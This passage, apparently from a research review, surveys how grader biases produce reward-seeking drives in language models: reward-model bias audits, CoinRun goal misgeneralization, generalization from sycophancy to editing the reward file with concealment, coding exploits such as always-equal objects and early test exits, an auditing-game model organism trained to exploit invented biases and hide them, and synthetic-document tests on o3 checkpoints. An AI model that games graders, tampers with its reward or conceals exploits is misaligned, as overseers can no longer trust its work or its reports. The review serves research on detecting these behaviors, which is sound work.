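Other verbal habits have less certain origins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviews research on words that models overuse, such as "delve". One 2024 study identified 21 such words in scientific abstracts. Its comparisons between models suggested training on human preferences as a plausible cause but did not establish the mechanism. The goblin case is unusual because OpenAI had the reward scores and could check them for the cause.

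### Biases that researchers have measured in graders

The Nerdy reward had a preference that nobody intended. Published reward models have many, and they provide the raw material for habits like the goblins. Fein and colleagues, whose results on length appeared earlier, tested the same five reward models for four other biases:

| Bias | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one |
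| Sycophancy | Had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right | The reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Answer order | Moved the correct answer to different positions in a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% depending on the position |
| Model style | Compared rewards with how typical each text was of ten language models | Correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models |

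All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. A language model trained with such a reward model gets more reward for sounding confident, even when it is guessing.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference, and removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. This made the reward models fairer to hedged answers. The method also worked on length, and in the oldest of the five models, the correlation between reward and length on a broad benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. It did not work on sycophancy, because when the models rewarded agreement with mistaken users less, they also got worse in some other way, such as rewarding agreement with correct users less. Fixing one bias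 can also make another matter more. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be entangled with a correction for length.

Researchers can test for these biases because they already suspect them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for biases nobody had thought of. They had a language model study responses and their rewards, propose features that the reward model might favor, and refine the most promising proposals over several rounds. To measure a feature A, they had other models rewrite each response twice with as few changes as possible, once with the feature and once without it. The strength of the bias is the average difference in reward:

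R(A) = E[ R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) ]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is the version with the feature and y₀ is the version without it. A feature counted as a bias if R(A) was positive but a capable language model, standing in for human judgment, usually preferred y₀.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard benchmark for reward models at the time and was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. The search covered 20 topics. Seventeen candidates reached the final test on new prompts, and ten passed. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the invented details only 16% of the time. The reward model also often gave a higher score to text with extra spaces between the words. The search found this by accident, starting from a single response that contained a typo.

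Some preferences depended on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favored lists when users asked how to do an everyday task, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A habit trained with this grader might stay limited to those questions, or it might spread to other topics as the goblin habit did.

### From a bias in the grader to a drive in the model

A grader's bias becomes a drive in the model trained on it only if the model produces the favored feature often enough for training to strengthen it, and the habit persists after the feature stops earning reward. Neither of these studies trained a language model to see whether it would pick up the biases, which Fein and colleagues list as a limitation.

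Extra spaces show why the first condition matters. A language model almost never puts three spaces between words, so Skywork-V2-8B could favor triple spaces throughout a whole training run without the trained model acquiring the habit. Goblins occasionally appear in playful prose, so training had some mentions of them to amplify.

There is good evidence that training amplifies a bias toward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier research finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback turns a slight skew toward length in the preference data into a much larger one in the trained model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes models that learn to write longer answers because these reliably score higher, whether or not they are more helpful. But a model with a general drive toward reward would also write long answers if the grader scored them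 higher, so this research doesn't show a specific drive toward length. Experiments that invent a grader bias and tell the model about it come closer to distinguishing a specific drive from a general one, as do experiments that measure how training on exploitable tasks changes a model's sensitivity to graders.

The goblin case goes further than the research on length because it includes a biased reward, a habit that grew during training, and responses to which that reward did not apply. It does not include a controlled change of grader, though experiments on small game-playing agents had included something similar years earlier.

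### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers built to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and the coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent that did well could have learned to go to the coin or simply to go right, and its behavior in those levels would have looked the same. When the researchers moved the coin to random positions, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over pits, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.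 The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from the more familiar failure in which an agent loses a skill, such as jumping.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout training, because it always came from the coin. In the goblin case, by contrast, the reward favored goblins under one prompt. A narrow drive can therefore develop even when the grader is unbiased, as long as some other feature accompanies the reward during training.

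Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was pursuing by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the critic, the part of the system that came closest to representing reward, had also learned a proxy, though a different one from the agent's.

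In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. The researchers compare such proxies to the human interest in food and love. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or provides more frequent feedback, as keys did.

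In CoinRun, an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin by accident, so success rates need careful reading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on correcting the agent's goal, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent ran straight past the coins it missed, and the paper suggests that it may have scored higher simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

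### How much variety removes the proxy

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins scattered only through the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

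The 2% result is a little surprising, since an agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of its reward on such a mixture. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave a proxy in place if the situations that separate it from the goal are rare enough, though 2% was evidently too frequent for that in CoinRun. The paper proposes training on the situations where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores a misplaced coin has high regret on that level, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that an agent that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret is protected from this failure.

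This kind of variety breaks the link between a proxy and the reward. It doesn't by itself favor a general drive toward reward, because an agent that learns to pursue coins has only replaced one specific goal with another.

It is harder to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In one of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues had agents trained to find a yellow line choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes, though both teams used the same training algorithm and similar networks. They had more success predicting preferences from an agent's training history, using a simple model that tracks ten hidden variables as training proceeds. They fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with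 two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order effects described earlier are real but explain a fairly small part of the variation.

### Why a small agent is a cleaner test

The evolutionary argument applies most directly to learners like the CoinRun agent, because they have no concept of a grader. The agent learned only from images of the game and had no memory from one frame to the next, so it couldn't notice that reaching the end of a level no longer brought a reward. It could acquire drives only toward things in its surroundings, and it acquired a drive to move toward the right-hand side of the level.

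The same behavior would have more possible explanations in a language model. The model might have copied the habit from text, as GPT-5.5 may have copied its goblins. It might believe that its grader still rewards the habit, or that a user who chose a playful personality would enjoy it. None of these explanations applies to an agent that has never seen text. The experimenters also controlled the reward completely, whereas OpenAI had to work out afterward which of its rewards had favored creatures.

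The same simplicity limits what CoinRun can show about language models. The agent could learn to pursue either of two features of the game, but it could not develop a general drive toward reward. The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can produce specific proxy drives when a general one is impossible. A language model that has read about graders could develop a general drive, and only experiments on language models can show how often that happens.

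## Whether models exploit graders they were never trained on

A model with a general drive toward reward should exploit a grader it was never trained on, provided it has learned or can infer what that grader rewards. A specific proxy drive, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, does not give it this ability. In the earliest experiments on this kind of transfer, researchers trained a model on graders it could exploit and then tested it on others. More recently, they have given models descriptions of a grader's weaknesses without ever rewarding them for exploiting those weaknesses.

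### From one exploitable task to another

In 2024, researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which a dishonest or harmful answer could earn the highest score. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four of them. Two sets rewarded agreeing with the user, one on matters of opinion and the other on matters of fact. A third rewarded telling a character what he already believed about an event he hadn't seen. In the fourth, the prompt showed how many points the grader would give each answer to a factual question, and a wrong answer could earn the most.

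The training method was expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five responses to each of 400 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Before answering, the model reasoned in a scratchpad that didn't count toward its score.

The other four sets tested for transfer. In one, the model chose between a correct program that failed a faulty unit test and a string of if-statements that passed every test. In another, the model was an email assistant and was rewarded for telling its owner to ignore a message that accused it of deleting emails. The remaining two offered approval or reward for unethical choices, such as submitting someone else's skyscraper plans as an original design. On average, the trained model chose the exploit 2.6 times as often as it had before training. The increase was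 19 percentage points in the programming set but one point in the email set.

The model's reasoning also included more about what its user or grader believed and how its answer would score. The researchers suggested, as in the argument from breadth, that training on several exploitable tasks strengthens whatever reasoning works on all of them. But the model exploited unfamiliar graders even without a scratchpad to reason in. It did so 25% of the time when they fine-tuned it on example answers with no scratchpad, compared with 35% with one.

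The experiment shows that exploitation transfers, but it doesn't establish why. Another possible explanation is that the models became less scrupulous in general. The exploit was usually the less scrupulous option, so such a model would choose it more often even without reasoning about graders. In most of the tests that used example answers, even training on honest and helpful examples increased exploitation, perhaps because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards.

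### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports training a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) describes the series as five gameable tasks. In the first, the model could echo a user's political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. At each stage, the model sometimes used the next exploit before being trained on it.

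Anthropic never trained the model on the final task. For that task, it told the model that it was undergoing reinforcement learning, gave it a hidden scratchpad and asked how far the training had got. While looking for the answer, the model could find a file that appeared to compute its reward and always returned −10, and a second file that checked whether anyone had changed the first. The model edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit the reward in 100,000 trials, whereas the first model's rate would predict about 137 cases.

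Anthropic then tried to remove the tampering. Training the model to be harmless made no significant difference. Training away its flattery made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. Flattery and tampering therefore seem to share some cause inside the model, which could be a drive to score well or a readiness to misbehave when it has the opportunity.

Readers of the transcripts found many of them less sinister than the word "tampering" suggests. A model can't learn anything from a reward that is always −10, and the model often described its edit as a repair. One reader examined 25 of the cases and judged that 14 seemed badly motivated, but that only six were both clearly badly motivated and hidden from the user. The researchers added a note to their paper saying that several of the seven successful cases involved honest attempts at the task and edits made out of confusion. One researcher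 still objected to calling such edits benign, since the user had asked only for a number.

In one transcript, the model set its reward to 15, decided it could now do anything, and wrote several lines of gibberish. It then decided that was enough fun and returned to the user's question, which an agent that cared only about reward would have had no reason to do.

### Why people cite the same result for opposite conclusions

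Turner cites this experiment as evidence that models don't optimize reward, while Anthropic presents it as the first demonstration that mild gaming can generalize to tampering. Both uses are legitimate, because the two claims need different evidence. The trained model tampered in 45 cases and a model without the training in none, which is a clear enough difference to show transfer. Reward optimization depends on how reliably the model chooses reward, and Turner's threshold of 70% is about 500 times the rate Anthropic observed.

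A low rate could also mean that the model rarely thought of the exploit. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that OpenAI models from 2024 could find gaming strategies by reflecting repeatedly within a single context, including some that never appeared in 10,000 trials without such reflection. The final task in Anthropic's series was also confusing, since no working training system would contain a reward file like that one.

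Even a low rate of tampering could be harmful. If tampering raised the reward, a training run with 100,000 opportunities to tamper would, at this rate, produce more than 100 cases for training to reinforce. For this reason, one researcher suggested that developers should worry about any rate above roughly one in a million, though he also thought they were very unlikely to give a model access to its own reward mechanism.

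### Learning to predict a flawed evaluator

Neither experiment tracked what a model learns about its grader during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracked this in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight coding model. The model was rewarded for passing an incomplete set of tests, which it couldn't see. A program could pass them without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the test run early, or by adding a configuration file that interferes with the tests. A complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, identified the real solutions.

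At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the evaluator would accept it and, if the evaluator would accept a wrong one, why. Two other language models scored its replies. Its scores passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about training step 27, for predicting the evaluator at about step 47, and for explaining exploits at about step 103. Frequent exploitation, which they defined as at least 25% of attempts at two consecutive checks, began only at about step 164.

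The scores also predicted later behavior. Some saved versions of the model exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of attempts but scored high on all three kinds of question. Twenty training steps later, their exploit rate was 37%. Versions that already exploited the tests in 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores reached only 25%.

An exploit can begin as an honest mistake that happens to earn reward, and the model may understand only later why it works. The policy-gradient rule allows for this because it strengthens a rewarded output whatever the reasoning behind it. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already submitting the object that equals anything at step 40, and it reasoned that this was a proper solution. By step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it acknowledged that the object didn't solve the problem and submitted it because the tests would accept it. Across the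 fixed collection of exploits, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

At about step 180, the researchers made copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model about the change. When they blocked two of the exploits, the model shifted to the remaining one, and within 60 steps it used that exploit in 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on which one was left open. When they rewarded real solutions instead, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and then to 3%, but the model's ability to recognize exploits hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, frequent exploitation resumed in 22 steps.

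The quick relapse shows that the model still knew the exploits, but it may not have kept a motive to use them. Even a simple habit that still occurs in 3% of attempts is frequent enough for training to strengthen. The relapse also doesn't serve as the new-grader test, because nobody told the model about the new rewards, so a reward-seeker and a model with a few habits would both have needed further training to adjust.

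An intervention gives better evidence that the knowledge matters. The researchers removed the directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The model's knowledge of its evaluator therefore helped produce the exploits, so at least on these tasks, the model came close to meeting the definition of a reward-seeker. But it could earn reward from all three exploits during training, so the experiment doesn't show that it would exploit a grader it knew only by description.

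### Exploiting biases known only from text

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, tested whether a model would exploit weaknesses that it had only read about. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known property so that they can study it. The original, from earlier in 2025, was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku with a hidden objective, which four teams of researchers investigated in an "auditing game". The replication uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public.

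The researchers started with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe what they say. The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, and credited the discovery to a fictional Oxford study. They claimed, for instance, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it makes no sense, and answers about sports that ask for the user's favorite teams. They also claimed that reward models penalize some responses, such as health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

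At this stage, the model had read about the biases but had earned nothing by exploiting them. The researchers then produced training data in three steps:

1. For each of many ordinary chat prompts, they sampled six responses. For four of these, they instructed the model to maximize its reward-model score and wrote the opening of a plan to exploit the biases. For the other two, they did neither.
2. A language model identified the biases that were relevant to each response and checked which of them the response exploited. The number exploited was the reward.
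3. They paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring ones, keeping only the final answers and not the plans.

They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The dataset, released under the name auditing-agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has about 63,300 rows.

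The data covered 46 of the biases. The researchers held out five others and discarded every example in which their classifier found a held-out bias relevant or present. A final stage of training taught the model to conceal what it was doing, which matched another invented bias, a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior.

To test the result, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five from training and the five held out. Exploiting the bias would be plainly inappropriate in response to these prompts. For example, a prompt for the chocolate bias was a request for a hummus recipe, and a prompt for the bias against recommending doctors was a question about home remedies for someone who had been vomiting blood for two days. Preference training made the model exploit both groups of biases more often, and the training in concealment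 didn't reduce this.

A set of separate habits can't easily explain the increase on the held-out biases. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes wouldn't lead a model to exploit a bias it has never practiced. The model must have learned through practice to exploit biases, and combined this with what it learned about the other biases from the documents.

### Why preference training generalized and imitation did not

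Sheshadri and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses. The model then exploited the practiced biases more often than it had after training on the documents alone, but it exploited the held-out biases less often.

They suspect that their filter was imperfect. It may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the response didn't exploit it. A model that imitates such examples learns not to exploit that bias. DPO is less vulnerable to this because it minimizes

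L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ is the worse one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two responses matters.

Suppose chocolate had been a held-out bias, the model added it to 10% of recipes, and the filter missed a pair in which neither recipe contained it. The probability of each recipe then includes a factor of 0.9 for leaving out chocolate. If the model stopped using chocolate altogether, that factor would rise to 1, and the log-probability of each recipe would increase by about 0.105. Training the model to imitate these recipes therefore discourages it from using chocolate. Under DPO the two increases cancel out, so the pair doesn't have this effect.

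The cancellation explains why DPO didn't suppress the held-out biases, but not why it increased their use. The researchers attribute the increase to the contrast within the pairs. The better response might differ from the worse one by a movie recommendation in one pair and an unnecessary decimal place in another. But in most pairs the better response exploits more of the biases, so all of these pairs can strengthen a general tendency to exploit biases. If this account is right, imitation failed partly because of how the data happened to be filtered, and it might have generalized too with cleaner data.

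### New preferences stated in the prompt

A model with a general drive toward reward should also exploit a bias it has only just learned about. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked it about an unrelated article. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Such a model should follow the reward model's preference more often than anyone else's.

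Training only slightly increased the Llama model's tendency to favor reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original Haiku model, the gap between reward models and other sources widened by 11 percentage points during training.

A later test of the replication found no gap between reward models and other audiences. An independent researcher stated a preference directly in the prompt and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Across 2,250 responses, the model's answers matched the preference 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time. The test could have missed a gap smaller than about four or five percentage points, and its scoring was crude. For example, it counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, so many answers would have qualified whatever the prompt said. It also never put a grader's preferences in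 conflict with a user's, so a model that simply followed stated preferences would have done well in every condition.

The held-out biases and the newly stated preferences together help distinguish several things that the model might have learned:

| What the model learned | Held-out bias from the documents | New preference of a reward model | Same preference from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate habit for each practiced bias | No increase | No increase | No increase |
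| "Do what the Oxford study describes" | Increase | No increase | No increase |
| "Do what reward models prefer" | Increase | Increase | No increase |
| "Do what anyone is said to prefer" | Increase | Increase | Increase |

The Llama results rule out the first row as a full explanation and fit the second row at least as well as the third. The Haiku result fits the third row better. The two models differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. For example, Haiku's training included reinforcement learning, which the replication replaced with DPO because it was simpler to run.

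### One internal feature for many biases

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside the Llama model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by total activity at the point where the model begins its reply and examined the top 20.

One of them, number 30277, was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as by putting a country's population in parentheses, writing an unnecessary decimal place, recommending a movie or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, both where they mentioned the Oxford study and where they described the biases.

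These behaviors have nothing in common on the surface, so the feature suggests that the model links them to one another and to its training text. It doesn't show what the link is, because a feature for "things that reward models score highly" would activate in the same places as one for "things from the Oxford study". In the original Llama model, the feature had no single clear meaning and responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry as well as machine learning. The researchers also didn't test whether suppressing the feature stopped the exploitation, a test that Beigi and colleagues ran on the directions they found.

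### Whether the model has a general drive

The documents may account for much of the generalization, because they presented 52 unrelated quirks as one kind of thing, with a shared cause and a shared source. A model that practiced 46 items from such a list could easily extend the pattern to the other five. Ordinary training text doesn't group a particular grader's quirks this way, and a model that had to discover on its own that its graders reward both chocolate and decimal places might never connect the two.

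The researchers also designed the preference data to produce this objective. When they generated the data, they told the model to maximize its score, and the reward counted only exploited biases. In ordinary training, the reward usually depends mostly on the quality of the work, and a bias contributes a small part. For the coding model, comment length accounts for only 0.2 of 1.6 points, so training would mostly strengthen good coding.

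Another possibility is that the documents taught the model that AI assistants behave this way, and it was playing that character. Before the concealment training, a user asked the model why it gave probabilities as odds as well as percentages. It replied that this was common among language models and came from biases in the reward models used to train them. It cited the Oxford research, but didn't say that it was trying to score well.

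A character that consistently tries to please reward models would still count as a reward-seeker under Højmark and colleagues' definition, because its beliefs about its grader would guide its behavior. The origin of the motive matters for predicting how other models will behave. If the motive came from a description of a character, it should appear in models that have read such descriptions and identify with them, but not necessarily in every model trained on biased rewards.

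Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, looked for the motive in another way. They trained a small set of additional weights that makes a modified model describe its own unusual behavior, and applied it to the Llama model. Asked 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the 52 biases, including one it had never practiced. Without the additional weights, it described only two. But it never described itself as trying to maximize its reward-model score.

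The model's missing admission is weak evidence that it had many separate habits and no overall aim. Shenoy and colleagues interpret it as a limitation of their method. They had trained the additional weights on models that each had one behavior to report, so the method may be poor at bringing out an aim behind dozens of behaviors. The increase on the held-out biases is stronger evidence that the model learned something broader.

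### What ordinary training would have to supply

The replication shows that a language model can exploit a supposed weakness in its grader that it has only read about, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. A model therefore doesn't need to be accidentally rewarded for each exploit before using it. This supports Turner's decision to withdraw his argument from timing for language models.

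For the same thing to happen in ordinary training, a model would first need text about its graders. Some exists already; Wang and colleagues, for example, have published plain descriptions of Skywork-V2-8B's biases. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data and may already be there.

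The model would also have to believe the text applied to its own grader. The invented documents made claims about reward models in general, whereas most published research describes particular ones, and a model usually doesn't know which one is scoring it. Finally, the model would have to act on such beliefs often enough, and gain enough reward by doing so, for training to strengthen the tendency. The replication used an explicit instruction and a prewritten plan to make sure this happened, so we can't infer from it how often a model would start acting on them unprompted.

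The replication also did not include a stale-proxy test. Researchers could run one by convincing the trained model that reward models now penalize chocolate in savory recipes, then asking it for a hummus recipe.

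## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Researchers can also use invented documents to help measure a model's motives. They take a model that nobody deliberately trained to please graders, change its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and see whether its behavior changes too. Without changing those beliefs, they sometimes cannot tell a reward-seeker from a model that follows its developers' intent. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, published the main study of this kind in July 2026.

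### Stating the preference in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes its grader rewards is to tell it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues added a note to short Python problems, saying that the grader rewarded one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In a matching set of prompts, they swapped the preferences. When they also instructed the model to serve one of these parties above all, the method correctly identified that party. Without that instruction, two checkpoints of o3 (copies saved at different points in its training) leaned toward the grader's preference.

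But the method did not consistently show which checkpoint sided more strongly with the grader. With the note in the user's message, the later checkpoint sided with the grader against users more strongly than the earlier one did (69 points versus 56), but the two were about equal in siding with the grader against the leadership. With the note elsewhere in the prompt, the earlier checkpoint sided with the grader more strongly in both comparisons.

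One likely reason is that a capable model may treat such a note as a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, considered in its reasoning whether a stated grader preference was a trap. With the note in the user's message, it favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. When the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose, it leaned slightly against the grader in both. The late o3 checkpoint was also generally worse than the early one at following instructions, which would weaken its response to the note regardless of its motives.

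Højmark and colleagues also fault this method for not showing the increase in reward-seeking that they expected with further training. This argument is weaker, because whether such an increase occurs is part of what they set out to measure.

### Why one new belief is not enough

They instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains the belief into the model's weights, so the test prompt doesn't have to state any conflict. The synthetic memos, style guides, news articles and papers describe the preferences of four authorities: the grader that scores code in OpenAI's training, the people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and the European Union. The European Union, with its fictional Digital Code Clarity Act, served as a control because a coding model would have little reason to think about it.

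The preferences concern three matters of Python style:

- building a list with a compact one-line "comprehension" or with an explicit loop
- writing text in double or single quotation marks
- catching errors and continuing, or letting the program fail at once

The researchers chose these as neutral matters of style, so a model has little reason to switch unless it cares what somebody prefers. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the preferences. If they did, a model might imitate the models it had read about, as the model in the auditing-game replication may have done.

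In early experiments, each model learned from documents about the preference of only one authority. When the researchers tried this on models they had trained to please a known authority, the models' style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

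This is the belief transfer described earlier. The model's inference is quite reasonable, so a better way of implanting beliefs wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To get around this, the researchers teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy the reverse. They train each copy on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users, and match the two halves in length and tone. They then give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

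Let R(G₊, D₋) be the share of comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader G prefers them and the other authority D does not, and R(G₋, D₊) the share from the copy with the opposite beliefs. The log-odds gap is

Δ = logit R(G₊, D₋) − logit R(G₋, D₊), where logit R = log( R / (1 − R) )

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader more than with the other authority. The researchers use log-odds because a share near 0% or 100% can't move many points. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 on this scale, and a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70. They smooth the shares slightly because the log-odds of exactly 0% or 100% are infinite.

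A simplified calculation shows what the gap measures. Suppose a model's ordinary leaning toward comprehensions is b in log-odds. Believing that the grader wants them adds g, believing that users want them adds u, and the opposite beliefs subtract the same amounts. The first copy is then at b + g − u and the second at b − g + u, so

Δ = 2(g − u)

The model's ordinary leaning cancels out of the gap, along with anything the documents do to both copies equally, such as making comprehensions more prominent. A model that acts purely from habit has a gap of zero because neither belief changes its behavior. A reward-seeker has a positive gap, and a model that serves its users has a negative one. But a model that cares equally about the grader and its users also has a gap of zero, and a positive gap shows only that the grader has more influence than users do.

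### Models trained to please a known authority

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each one, they prompted the model to serve either the grader, the user or the leadership in tasks where the three wanted different things, and kept the attempts where it did. They then rewrote the reasoning so that serving that party appeared to be the model's own wish, and finetuned a fresh copy on the result. When asked directly whom they served, the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership-pleasing model named the leadership 94% of the time, and the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time.

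On the short Python problems, each model's gaps showed that it favored the authority it was trained to please. For instance, the grader-pleasing model wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method again correctly identified the favored authority for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but on all three it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader over users.

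The researchers attribute this result to that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, which training had to overcome, and the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well. Its gap had still moved toward users, compared with the original's, on all four sets of tasks. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the result. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model's motives than at showing which authority has the most influence. If the documents about graders are more convincing than the others, that should affect a model's gap both before and after further training, so it can't easily explain a rise between the two.

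The organisms were also easy cases because they openly reasoned about pleasing their chosen authority. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a list of follow-up questions from the same research project, points out that each organism answered only a yes-or-no question. It suggests building models whose motives vary in strength by known amounts, to test whether the size of the gap reflects that strength.

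### Four checkpoints from o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. They needed 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, because the four authorities form six pairs and each pair required three style features in two directions. The copies wrote code for 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these sets place the code in a morally loaded scenario, such as falsifying a compliance report, but the researchers counted only the code's style for this measurement.

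Averaged over all 14 sets, the grader's gap over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, though users probably gained slightly on EU law. The researchers used the sampled outputs to calculate the probability that each average gap was larger at the late checkpoint. It was 1.000 for all three pairs involving the grader, 0.623 for users over leadership, 0.835 for leadership over EU law and 0.980 for users over EU law.

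The increase varied considerably by task. The table gives the same probabilities for the four original sets:

| Tasks | Grader over users | Grader over leadership | Grader over EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after making a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

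On the ethical dilemmas, the grader's gap over users more likely shrank than grew. In the ten added sets, 20 of 30 comparisons with the grader exceeded 0.95. On average, these results support a general drive that strengthens during training, because a fixed habit of writing comprehensions wouldn't respond to the grader's preferences. But a drive that operated equally across tasks should have produced a more even increase. Either the drive depends on the setting, or the models didn't always recall the new beliefs.

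The probabilities also account only for randomness in sampling outputs. Each setting uses a single finetuned copy for all 14 sets of tasks, so a quirk of that copy could affect them all. Such quirks are probably small. When the researchers finetuned a smaller model five times on overlapping selections of documents, its share of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 88%.

### Whether later checkpoints just remember the documents better

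A later checkpoint might absorb the documents better or recall them more often. The researchers argue that a general increase in obedience to authorities would have widened the other gaps too. But in the simplified calculation, doubling the effect of every belief doubles 2(g − u), and a gap near zero stays near zero. If the grader already had more influence than the others, and the others had about equal influence, better absorption alone would widen only the gaps that involve the grader.

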